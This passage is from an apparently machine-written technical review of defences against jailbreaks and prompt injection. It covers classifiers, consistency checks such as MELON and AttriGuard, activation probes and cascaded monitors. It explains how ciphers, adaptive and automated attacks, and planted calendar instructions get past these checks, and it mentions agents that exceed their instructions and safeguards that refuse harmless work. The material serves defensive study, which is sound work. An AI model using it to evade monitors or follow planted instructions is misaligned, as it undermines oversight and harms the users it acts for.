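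Honest users seem to have benefited from the change. The exchange classifier refused 380 requests per million in ordinary traffic, about half the previous system's 730, although Anthropic had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the same collection of public conversations. Context could explain the difference, since a passage about toxic fumes looks less alarming after a question about ventilating a laboratory. However, the figures come from the first week of each system's deployment, so the two systems were handling different users and requests.

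### What a disguise does to the answer

A disguise that fools the classifier can still make the model's answer worse, because decoding the request and encoding the reply leaves the model less capacity for the problem itself. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4, and the more damaging one lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 32.3%. Guessing would have scored 25%, since each question has four options.

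The exchange classifier was built to stop attacks in which the answer's meaning depends on the question. Neither disguise worked that way, so the figures don't show how much quality an attacker loses with such an attack.

They are also an outdated guide to stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%.

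Much of the improvement came from decoding. Stronger models could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that understands the question can usually answer it. Reasoning declined more than recall, with an average loss across all models of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that required the model to act on its own, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. An attacker who wants a few facts may therefore lose almost nothing, while one who needs a long plan could still lose a lot. Multiple-choice tests may also understate the damage to written instructions, where one garbled quantity can ruin the whole procedure.

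Zhu and colleagues then measured how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Most rarely succeeded. Some elaborate ciphers got through between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The exchange classifier therefore makes attacks harder for people who rely on disguises like these, because it tends to catch the ones that leave the answer intact.

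The automated attack that Davies and colleagues developed at UK AISI avoided this trade-off. It evaded the classifier 92–100% of the time and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did no more damage to the answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on a loss of answer quality in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

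The queries this method needs are cheap, but according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, it took months of research to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help from its inventors. UK AISI concludes that judging one interaction at a time is not enough and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

### Context or separation

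Unlike Anthropic, FAR.AI chose not to show the user's request to the output classifier in the pipeline that McKenzie and colleagues built. Where they used an existing safeguard model that expected both sides of the conversation, they left the user's side blank. They reasoned that an attacker controls every word of the request, so a trick that gets it past the input classifier might also work on any later classifier that reads it, and the two layers would then fail together.

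A filter that reads only the answer is harder for an attacker to influence, because the attacker has to get the main model to write the misleading text, and the model may refuse, garble it or leave it out. An exchange classifier also reads the request, so the attacker can put the misleading text there. Anthropic's version is more exposed than it needs to be because it uses the same classifier for the first check and all the later ones. Any blind spot that lets a request through at the start is still there when the classifier checks the answer.

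The success of the automated attack suggests that this worry is justified. Its disguise is entirely in the request and leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the disguise and answer normally. An output classifier without access to the request would have received an undisguised harmful answer. It might have caught many of those answers, but Zhu and colleagues did not test such a classifier.

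However, the staged attack still succeeded on 71% of the requests against FAR.AI's own pipeline despite the separation, because its designers found a way to attack the output classifier through the model. The experiment also did not measure the effect of separation, because it included no version with an exchange classifier for comparison.

The two groups were also dealing with different kinds of harm. McKenzie and colleagues chose questions with no innocent use, so a useful answer would usually look dangerous by itself, and withholding the question from the filter makes little difference. They expected real pipelines to include a classifier that reads both the question and the answer, to settle cases that would otherwise be ambiguous. Anthropic's testers had a strong incentive to create such ambiguity, and a filter that couldn't see the question could do little about it.

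Cunningham and colleagues note that an exchange classifier could work alongside one that reads only the answer, although they tested the simpler arrangement. In a hypothetical set of 45 attacks that get past the model's own refusals, 25 produce an answer that makes sense only with the question, 15 include text in the request that misleads any classifier reading it, and five use both methods. The answer-only classifier misses 30 of the attacks and the exchange classifier misses 20, but only the five that use both methods get past both classifiers.

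Attackers would soon learn to use both methods every time, so the benefit depends on how hard they are to combine. The text that misleads the exchange classifier has to keep working alongside instructions for disguising the answer, which the classifier can detect. Disguising the answer would also cause some of the quality loss that the automated attack avoids. But the developer would have to pay for another model and accept its false refusals. Anthropic has since turned to a different second check, a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations.

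## Checking that request, answer and actions agree

An exchange classifier scores the request and answer together for harm. A consistency check instead compares two stages of a pipeline and blocks the exchange if they do not match, even when neither looks harmful. An early version inferred the request from a chatbot's answer. Most later versions are for agents, which are language models that also take actions such as sending emails or editing files. These checks compare the agent's actions with what the user asked for.

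### Guessing the request from the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, used the answer, over which an attacker has less control, to recover what a disguised request had hidden. Backtranslation has four steps:

1. The main model responds to the request. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses which request led to it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several.
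3. The main model receives the guessed request, which no longer contains the disguise.
4. If the model refuses the guess, the pipeline refuses the original request too. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

The warning sign is that the same model accepts one version of a request and refuses the other. A bad guess can therefore cost an honest user a good answer. To limit this, the researchers calculated how likely the main model would be to write the original answer in reply to the guess:

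ℓ = (1/N) Σ log P(oᵢ | s′, o₁…oᵢ₋₁),

where s′ is the guessed request and o₁ to o_N are the first N tokens of the answer. If ℓ is too low, the pipeline discards the guess and releases the answer. On harmless questions, the small open model Vicuna scored 6.80 out of 10 for quality without the defence, 6.11 with backtranslation alone and 6.34 with this filter added.

Attackers can also exploit the filter, because an answer the second model can't interpret is likely to produce a poor guess and get through. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ciphers may defeat the method. Like any filter that reads only the answer, the second model may also mistake poison-making instructions for a soup recipe.

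Backtranslation roughly doubled the time needed to answer an ordinary question, from 42 to 87 seconds on the researchers' hardware. Stopping the second response after 20 tokens, usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut the time to 50 seconds.

The researchers tested the defence on 50 harmful requests with PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt. GPT-3.5 alone withstood 36% of the attacks. With backtranslation it withstood 88%, but only 76% when PAIR refined its prompts against the defended system. For Vicuna, the corresponding figures were 8%, 94% and 56%. PAIR ran for only three rounds in each of 20 parallel conversations, so a longer attack would probably have succeeded more often. The scoring also favoured the defence, because an attack counted as successful only if a judging model rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harm.

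### An assistant that does too much

Suppose a user asks a calendar assistant, "When is my dentist appointment this week?" The assistant reads the week's entries, finds the appointment on Thursday at three, and then proposes moving the team meeting to Friday. A harm classifier would probably allow this because moving a meeting isn't harmful, but nothing in the user's question calls for it. The assistant is following a request that somebody wrote in the notes of a lunch invitation.

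This is a mild case of indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. In a serious case, the agent might forward private files or send money. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training is the wrong tool here, because the harm depends on how the authority the agent uses compares with the authority the user granted, and the output alone does not show this.

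Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed comparing each instruction with the user's stated tasks. A language model extracts the tasks t₁, t₂ and so on from the user's messages. It also extracts every instruction e from the agent's plans, its tool calls (the commands it gives to other software) and the material it reads. It then scores from 0 to 1 how much e contributes to each task, and adds up the scores:

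C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + …

If the total is zero, or below a very small threshold, Task Shield flags the instruction. It blocks a flagged tool call and reminds the agent what the user wanted. In the calendar example, reading the entries contributes to answering the question, but moving the meeting does not. The rule is lenient because useful steps are often indirect. For instance, an agent must find out which rooms are free before it can book one.

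### Running the agent a second time

In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) check an agent's actions without having a model judge their relevance. They reasoned that an agent following planted instructions would do much the same thing whatever the user had asked. MELON, short for "masked re-execution and tool comparison", therefore runs the agent twice. The second run keeps all the material the agent has read but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the material and carrying out any instructions in it.

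MELON compares every tool call c in the real run with every call h that the masked run has made so far, and raises an alarm if

sim(c, h) > 0.8

for any pair, where sim measures how close the two calls are in meaning. It keeps the earlier masked calls because the masked run, with no real task to do first, may reach the planted instruction sooner. In the calendar example, the masked run has no reason to look up a dentist. If it still tries to move the team meeting, the runs match and MELON stops the assistant. Agreement between the two runs is thus a bad sign, because it means the user's request made no difference.

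Both groups tested their defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. The figures below are for GPT-4o agents facing the most successful fixed attack.

| | No defence (Jia) | Task Shield | No defence (Zhu, Yang) | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's tasks completed, no attack | 69% | 73% | 80% | 68% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 50% | 70% | 54% | 33% |
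| Attacker's tasks completed | 48% | 2% | 51% | 1% |

With no defence and no attack, the agent completed 67 of the 97 tasks in one study and 78 in the other. Task Shield's apparent gain of four tasks, with each task tried once, is well within that difference. MELON's loss of 12 tasks is harder to dismiss. It raised nine false alarms, all on tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu, Yang and colleagues argue that these alarms were justified because anybody who can edit the list can direct the agent, but the agent still failed to do what the user asked. The false alarms also leave three of the lost tasks unexplained.

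The two defences differ most in how much work gets done under attack. MELON ends the whole job when it raises an alarm, while Task Shield blocks the flagged action and lets the agent carry on. An attacker who fails to take over an agent guarded by MELON may therefore still stop the agent from finishing the job.

MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, but the two runs can happen in parallel, which limits the delay. Task Shield needs model calls to extract and score the instructions in each message, and the cost of queries limited Jia and colleagues to a single benchmark.

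MELON compares only tool calls, so it misses planted text that affects only what the agent says. Of 66 attacks it missed across three models, 48 were of this kind, for example getting the agent to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase.

Its designers also give a mathematical guarantee for a larger version, which repeats the masked run with n different neutral tasks and averages the results. If the average match is 0.3 for clean material and 0.7 for material with planted instructions, and the threshold is 0.5, the probability of an error of either kind is at most

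e^(−2n × 0.2²),

or about 0.03% for 100 runs. (The paper gives 0.018%, which does not follow from its formula.) As with voting over perturbed copies of a prompt, the calculation requires the runs to err independently. Here they all use the same model and read the same planted text. It also takes for granted that the average match for planted instructions stays above the threshold. If an attacker pushes the average below it, extra runs make a miss more likely, and 100 of them would cost far more than the agent itself.

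### Attackers who know about the check

The attacks in the table used fixed wording that wasn't adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which got past all of them, most more than 90% of the time. One of the 12, MELON, failed 76% of the time against an attack that didn't take its design into account and 95% of the time against one that did.

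They deliberately gave their attacks plenty of computing power to test whether each defence was reliable, not how hard it was to break. MELON may therefore still make attacks harder, but the near-zero success rate of fixed attacks is little indication of how much harder. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in tests on a small open model, where defences that looked strong against fixed attacks did worse once the attacker could observe the results and revise the text.

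The most direct reply from defenders is AttriGuard, which He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, tested with an attack adapted from the one that had broken MELON. AttriGuard also runs the agent twice, but it keeps the user's request and weakens the influence of the outside material. For every step that includes a tool call, it does the following:

1. A language model rewrites what the agent has read. It turns commands into reports in the third person, puts computer-readable structures into plain prose and tones down claims that some action is necessary.
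2. The agent runs again from the same point, with the same history of actions but the rewritten material.
3. If the second run proposes the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, a judging model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.
4. If the second run doesn't use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

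The lunch invitation would now contain only a statement that, according to the text, the team meeting should move to Friday. An assistant asked about a dentist would probably not move the meeting, so the proposed move would fail the check. The first run still uses the original entries, so the rewriting can't garble the time of the appointment.

He and colleagues define the influence of the outside material on a call c as

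CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p(c) is the probability of the call with the original material and p₀(c) its probability when the material can supply facts but cannot steer the agent. Suppose the assistant moves the meeting 80% of the time after reading the original invitation and 1% of the time after reading a neutral version. CE is then log 80, or about 4.4. For looking up the appointment, which the assistant does almost every time in both cases, CE is close to zero. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a single second run as a rough test.

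Unlike Task Shield, this method does not depend on whether an action looks relevant. He and colleagues point out that planted text can include a reason that makes an unrelated action seem necessary, which could mislead a relevance check.

In tests, AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack, used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent and reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed by about 3%. When attackers had full knowledge of the defence, their adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Adaptive attacks succeeded between 29.5% and 82% of the time against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. This is the best evidence so far that a consistency check can make an adaptive attack harder, but it comes from AttriGuard's own designers.

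He and colleagues also left some of the hardest cases out of the test: attacks that work through text alone, the kind that made up most of MELON's misses, and tasks in which the user hands a decision entirely to outside material, the kind that caused its false alarms. This removed only 62 of 944 attack cases and four of 96 user tasks, but AttriGuard's results are still not directly comparable with MELON's published ones.

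The 6.6% also comes from automated attacks. On some of the scenarios Nasr and colleagues studied, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Larger attack budgets also raise the success rate. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model withstood 87% of attacks limited to 150 queries but only 66% at the largest budget.

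### Checking against a plan made in advance

A defender can also keep outside material away from the reference. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a separate planner that receives only the user's request and a list of the available tools, and lists the actions the task needs. PlanGuard blocks any tool that isn't in the plan. If the agent uses a planned tool with unexpected details, a language model decides whether the difference is only in formatting or changes the action's purpose. For the question about the dentist, the plan would include reading the calendar but not changing it.

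Planted text cannot alter such a plan, but the agent also cannot adjust it to anything it learns along the way. Some requests, such as "read the invitation and do whatever is needed to accept it", cannot be fully planned in advance. He and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction in CaMeL, a stricter system from Google DeepMind that also plans before reading. CaMeL stopped all the fixed attacks but completed about 20% fewer tasks and used five times as many tokens.

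*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a common test for systems that control an agent's actions, including CaMeL. The attacker would know the policy, and the researchers would count how often the system failed and how often it asked the user for approval. Approval requests matter because planted text might trick the user into approving an action that the system would otherwise have blocked.

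### Commercial versions

By August 2026, Anthropic had made a check of this kind the default in Claude Code, its programming agent (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). The agent used to ask before running commands, and users approved 93% of the requests, often without much attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, a classifier that compares each risky action with what the user has authorised and with a list of dangerous kinds of action. To save computing, the classifier doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project. Other actions go through a cascade, in which a quick yes-or-no filter passes suspicious ones to a slower stage that reasons about them.

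The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the material the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Planted text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve a bad action. However, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic also tried withholding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

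On 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. These test sets were fixed, so the results do not measure how well the classifier would do against an adaptive attacker. A false alarm usually disrupts the user little because the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

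Google has built a similar check for the agent in its Chrome browser. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action after the agent has finished planning and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, it receives only a description of the action, not the web page that may have prompted it. It also reviews a page's attempts to take the browser to a new site.

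### When agreement is evidence

These checks work only if the attacker doesn't control the reference. When somebody plants instructions in a document, the user's request is a good reference because the attacker didn't write it. An action that doesn't follow from the request must have come from either planted text or the agent's own mistake.

Even an honest request may be too vague to show what the user has authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an AI to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it erase the work's history. Requests that leave a decision to the AI are even harder to judge. Jia and colleagues count the items on a user's to-do list as legitimate tasks, MELON treats them as a likely attack, and AttriGuard leaves the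 clearest cases of such requests out of scope.

When the user is the attacker, the request, answer and action can all agree and still be harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a threatening email, and it does. Task Shield allows the action because it contributes directly to the stated task. Nothing in MELON's masked run prompts the email, and AttriGuard's second run sends it again, so neither defence flags it. MELON explicitly assumes that every user's task is legitimate, and Jia and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work. Backtranslation can catch a malicious user, but only because it also relies on the model's training to refuse.

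A developer worried about staged attacks by its own users would therefore gain little from these checks in an ordinary chatbot, and would still need classifiers that look for harm. In an agent, the checks might help those classifiers indirectly. A malicious user can hide harmful instructions from an input classifier that reads only the typed request by putting them in an uploaded document. If a consistency check stops the agent from following instructions that the request doesn't cover, the user has to put more of the harmful purpose into the request, where the classifier can read it. The experiments on Task Shield, MELON and AttriGuard were designed around an honest user, so they did not measure this benefit.

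## Combining a probe inside the model with a separate classifier

Consistency checks do little against malicious users, so developers still need classifiers that look for harm. Anthropic's exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, but in January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described a design that needs much less. A small detector called a linear probe scores the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes each token. If that score is high enough, a separate classifier scores the text of the exchange, and the pipeline bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

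### The cost of screening everything

Before adding the probe, Anthropic tried a cascade of two text classifiers. A small model screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small model used about a third as much computing per exchange. Screening 100 exchanges therefore took as much computing as 33 runs of the larger model, which then checked only about ten of them. Screening took up 77% of the cascade's computing, so the obvious next step was a first stage that used less.

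Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found high-risk vulnerabilities in this cascade at almost the same rate as in the exchange classifier, and none of them was a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that outside experts, working apart from the programme, did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. That bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

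### From activations to a score

The guarded model has to calculate its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. At token t it calculates

pₜ = σ(w·aₜ + b),

where aₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The number inside the brackets, zₜ, is called the logit. A logit of zero means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, and higher logits mean a greater chance.

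Cunningham and colleagues use open models from Google to illustrate how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a high logit for no good reason, and one false alarm is enough to stop an answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

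z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, and the probe doesn't flag the text. A harmful passage usually raises the scores of many tokens in a row, so the average rises too. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The other change to the training deals with a problem in the labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless page about laboratory ventilation, and only one goes on to discuss a nerve agent. If training counted every token equally, it would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared page, since half the exchanges that begin this way are harmful. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token by

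exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. A token with an average of −3 then counts about 400 times less than one with an average of 3. The probe can give the ventilation page a low score at almost no penalty, even in the harmful exchange. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm dominates the total error, which suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer.

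The probe trained without either change let through the most attacks. Each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best. Probes that read every layer also worked better than those that read only some.

### Cascades and parallel layers

In a plain cascade, an exchange is blocked only if both detectors flag it. In parallel layers, either detector can block it alone. Suppose a cheap detector flags 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless requests, while a costlier one flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the results are:

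| | Plain cascade | Parallel layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that escape | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.1% | 10.9% |

The cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of attacks, so 14.5% escape. An attack gets past parallel layers only if both miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time. The cascade does better on harmless requests, because it refuses one only when both detectors wrongly flag it. Its true refusal rate would probably be somewhat above 0.1%, since the two detectors often wrongly flag the same requests.

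A developer using parallel layers would not accept refusing 10.9% of harmless requests and would raise the lower-compute detector's threshold. If that detector then flagged 60% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests, 4% of attacks would escape and about 1.1% of harmless requests would be refused. The parallel layers would still stop more attacks than the cascade, but the cascade would refuse fewer harmless requests and use much less computing, because its higher-compute detector does not have to run on all traffic.

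Someone planning a staged attack must get past both detectors when the layers are parallel, but only one of them in a plain cascade. If the attacker keeps the first detector's score low, the second never runs. For the same reason, detectors that miss different attacks strengthen parallel layers but weaken a plain cascade. If the two detectors' misses in the example overlapped as much as possible, 10% of attacks would escape the cascade instead of 14.5%.

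### Averaging the two scores

Anthropic's design is a cascade with one important change. When the probe escalates an exchange, the classifier doesn't decide alone. The pipeline calculates

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

and compares the result with a threshold. Take a threshold of zero for illustration. If a disguised request for a weapon recipe gets 3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, the total is 1.2 and the pipeline blocks it, although the classifier alone would have let it through. If a student's question about pesticides gets 1 and −4, the total is −1.25 and the student gets an answer. A high score from one detector can make up for a miss by the other, as in parallel layers, but only after escalation. An attack that keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold for the whole answer still gets through.

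Averaging is useful only if the detectors pick up different information. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers' attacks had been used as training data. The researchers set every detector to refuse 0.1% of a collection of public conversations. Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, less often than against the small text classifier and almost as rarely as against the larger one.

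The researchers ranked the exchanges by each detector's score and compared the rankings. The larger classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with the small classifier's, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This could just mean that the probe's scores are noisier. Better evidence that the probe complements the larger classifier is that together they let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two text classifiers together.

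One plausible explanation is that a model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer, so its activations may reveal a meaning that the text hides. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes defended against ciphers better than language models did.

The comparison overstates the pair's performance, because the researchers chose the mixing weight that gave the lowest attack success rate on the same exchanges they used for the test. The effect is probably small, since equal weights did almost as well. A more serious limitation is that the attacks were recordings, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The researchers also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens and counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point, even after some of the harmful material had appeared.

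The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block exchanges alone. It also ties the safeguard to one model, because a new model has different activations and needs a newly trained probe. A company that uses a model only through an API usually can't read the activations.

### Results in production

Anthropic used the combined system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. It paid testers to attack the system under much the same rules as in the tests of the earlier cascade. It also ran the system in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

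| | Two text classifiers | Probe and text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' queries | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 |
| Queries per high-risk vulnerability | 114,000 | 198,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found by bounty testers | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic passed to the second stage | about 10% | 5.5% |
| Computing, compared with the exchange classifier | 19% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |

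The clearest result is that the new system needs only about one fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing. Running the text classifier on only 5.5% of traffic cuts computing by a factor of about 18, and most of the remaining reduction comes from newer, more efficient classifiers. If the exchange classifier added about 36% to the computing needed to run the main model, as estimated earlier, the new system adds less than 1%.

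Escalation also means fewer refusals for honest users. The pipeline refused fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. If the probe had blocked every exchange it flagged, the pipeline would have refused 5.5% of traffic, about 110 times as much as it did. Its refusal rate was still slightly higher than that of the two text classifiers, but the two systems handled different traffic.

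The evidence that the system is harder to break is much weaker. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of any system they tested, and it had the fewest discoveries per query. But if the new system were as vulnerable as the two text classifiers, it would still have at most one of the six vulnerabilities about half the time by chance. Even if it were only as strong as Anthropic's original pair of filters, a result this good would occur by chance about one time in seven.

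The absence of a universal jailbreak is even less conclusive. Testers had found four in the original filters, and at that rate they would have about a one in three chance of finding none in 198,000 queries. The experts who broke the earlier cascade with automated tools had also shown that the bounty programme could miss universal jailbreaks. The results therefore support the modest claim that Anthropic made its safeguards far cheaper to run without making them noticeably easier to break.

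### Google's probes for Gemini

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these read only the user's side of the conversation and don't check the model's answer.

The main problem was prompt length. Storing and processing the activations of very long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, so the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. A linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long code. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code.

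Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but creates many more chances for a false alarm. One probe that did this missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Another used a running average, as Anthropic's does in live use. It missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. These figures may not apply to Anthropic's probe, because Anthropic trains it differently and it reads more layers. Anthropic's recorded attacks were too short to show whether the figures apply.

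The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests calculates a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. The weights depend on the activations, so informative tokens count for more. The table compares the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify the same prompts.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
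| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks and long prompts, while Flash did better on stories and gradual attacks. This suggests that the two detectors have different strengths, as Anthropic also found. However, error rates for whole categories don't show whether the detectors miss the same individual prompts.

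Google's cascade has two thresholds. It allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between. Suppose the probe gives high scores to 60 of 100 attacks, middling scores to 30 and low scores to ten, and the language model catches 90% of the attacks it receives. A plain cascade would send the 90 attacks with high or middling scores to the language model and catch 81. Google's would block the 60 with high scores immediately and catch 27 of the 30 with middling scores, for a total of 87. Neither can catch the ten with low scores. The drawback of Google's design is that it blocks a harmless prompt with a very high score without checking it with the language model.

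A cascade with Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error measure is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so different weights might change the ranking. The uncertainty ranges of most settings also overlap.

Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The stories in the table were a mild test, since another model wrote each one in a single attempt, without learning from failures, yet the probe still missed more than two in five of them. Google has nevertheless put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini, which makes sense if their purpose is to match a more expensive monitor at a lower cost.

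### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

The first stage of a cascade can also screen for a topic instead of harm. OpenAI introduced such a system for biology in July 2025, when it launched an agent in ChatGPT. A fast classifier flags content related to biology. A reasoning model then classifies the flagged content by category of biological threat, if any applies, and determines whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

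A topic filter sends both a student's homework and a request for a weapon to the second tier, so it needs more computing than a filter that looks for suspicious intent. But to evade a topic filter, an attacker has to hide the subject itself, which is harder than making a biology question sound innocent. The testers who got Claude to use harmless substitutes for chemical names showed that this is sometimes possible.

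OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, and the classifier caught 96% in tests. About 26% of what it flagged was not about biology, which mattered little because the reasoning model would check it. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set, and 35% of its alarms were false. Its mistakes affect users because it makes the final decision.

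If both rates applied to the same attacks and the errors were independent, the monitor would catch about 80% of them. The real figure could be quite different, because OpenAI tested the topic classifier on examples resembling ordinary traffic but tested the reasoning model on borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how the same monitor performed with a stronger model. Testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, and OpenAI reviewed 60 examples. The monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were not harmful. This shows that the monitor adds a great deal of protection beyond the model's own refusals, at least when the attacker has not adapted the attack to it.

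UK AISI had more help, including details of the monitor's design, the rules it applied and the reasoning it produced. The institute found several jailbreaks that beat the model but not the monitor, and one that beat every layer. OpenAI said it was patching that one and that an ordinary user trying to develop it would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned.

OpenAI later also added probes, introducing activation classifiers for sensitive subjects with GPT-5.6 in 2026. They can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to continue, which is similar to Anthropic's cascade.

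OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for its GPT-5.6 Sol model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that they also interfere with harmless work, and lets affected users retry a prompt on a less capable model. The tenfold increase reflects the safeguards as a whole and a deliberately more cautious setting, so it does not show how much the probes contributed.

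## Do different safeguards miss the same attacks?

Anthropic's probe and text classifier together let through fewer recorded attacks than either did alone, so they probably miss somewhat different attacks. Developers who combine other safeguards usually assume that theirs do too. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who tested this assumption on seven safeguards in August 2026, point out that researchers tend to infer it from how different the mechanisms look. An older experiment on computer programs gives reason to doubt that inference.

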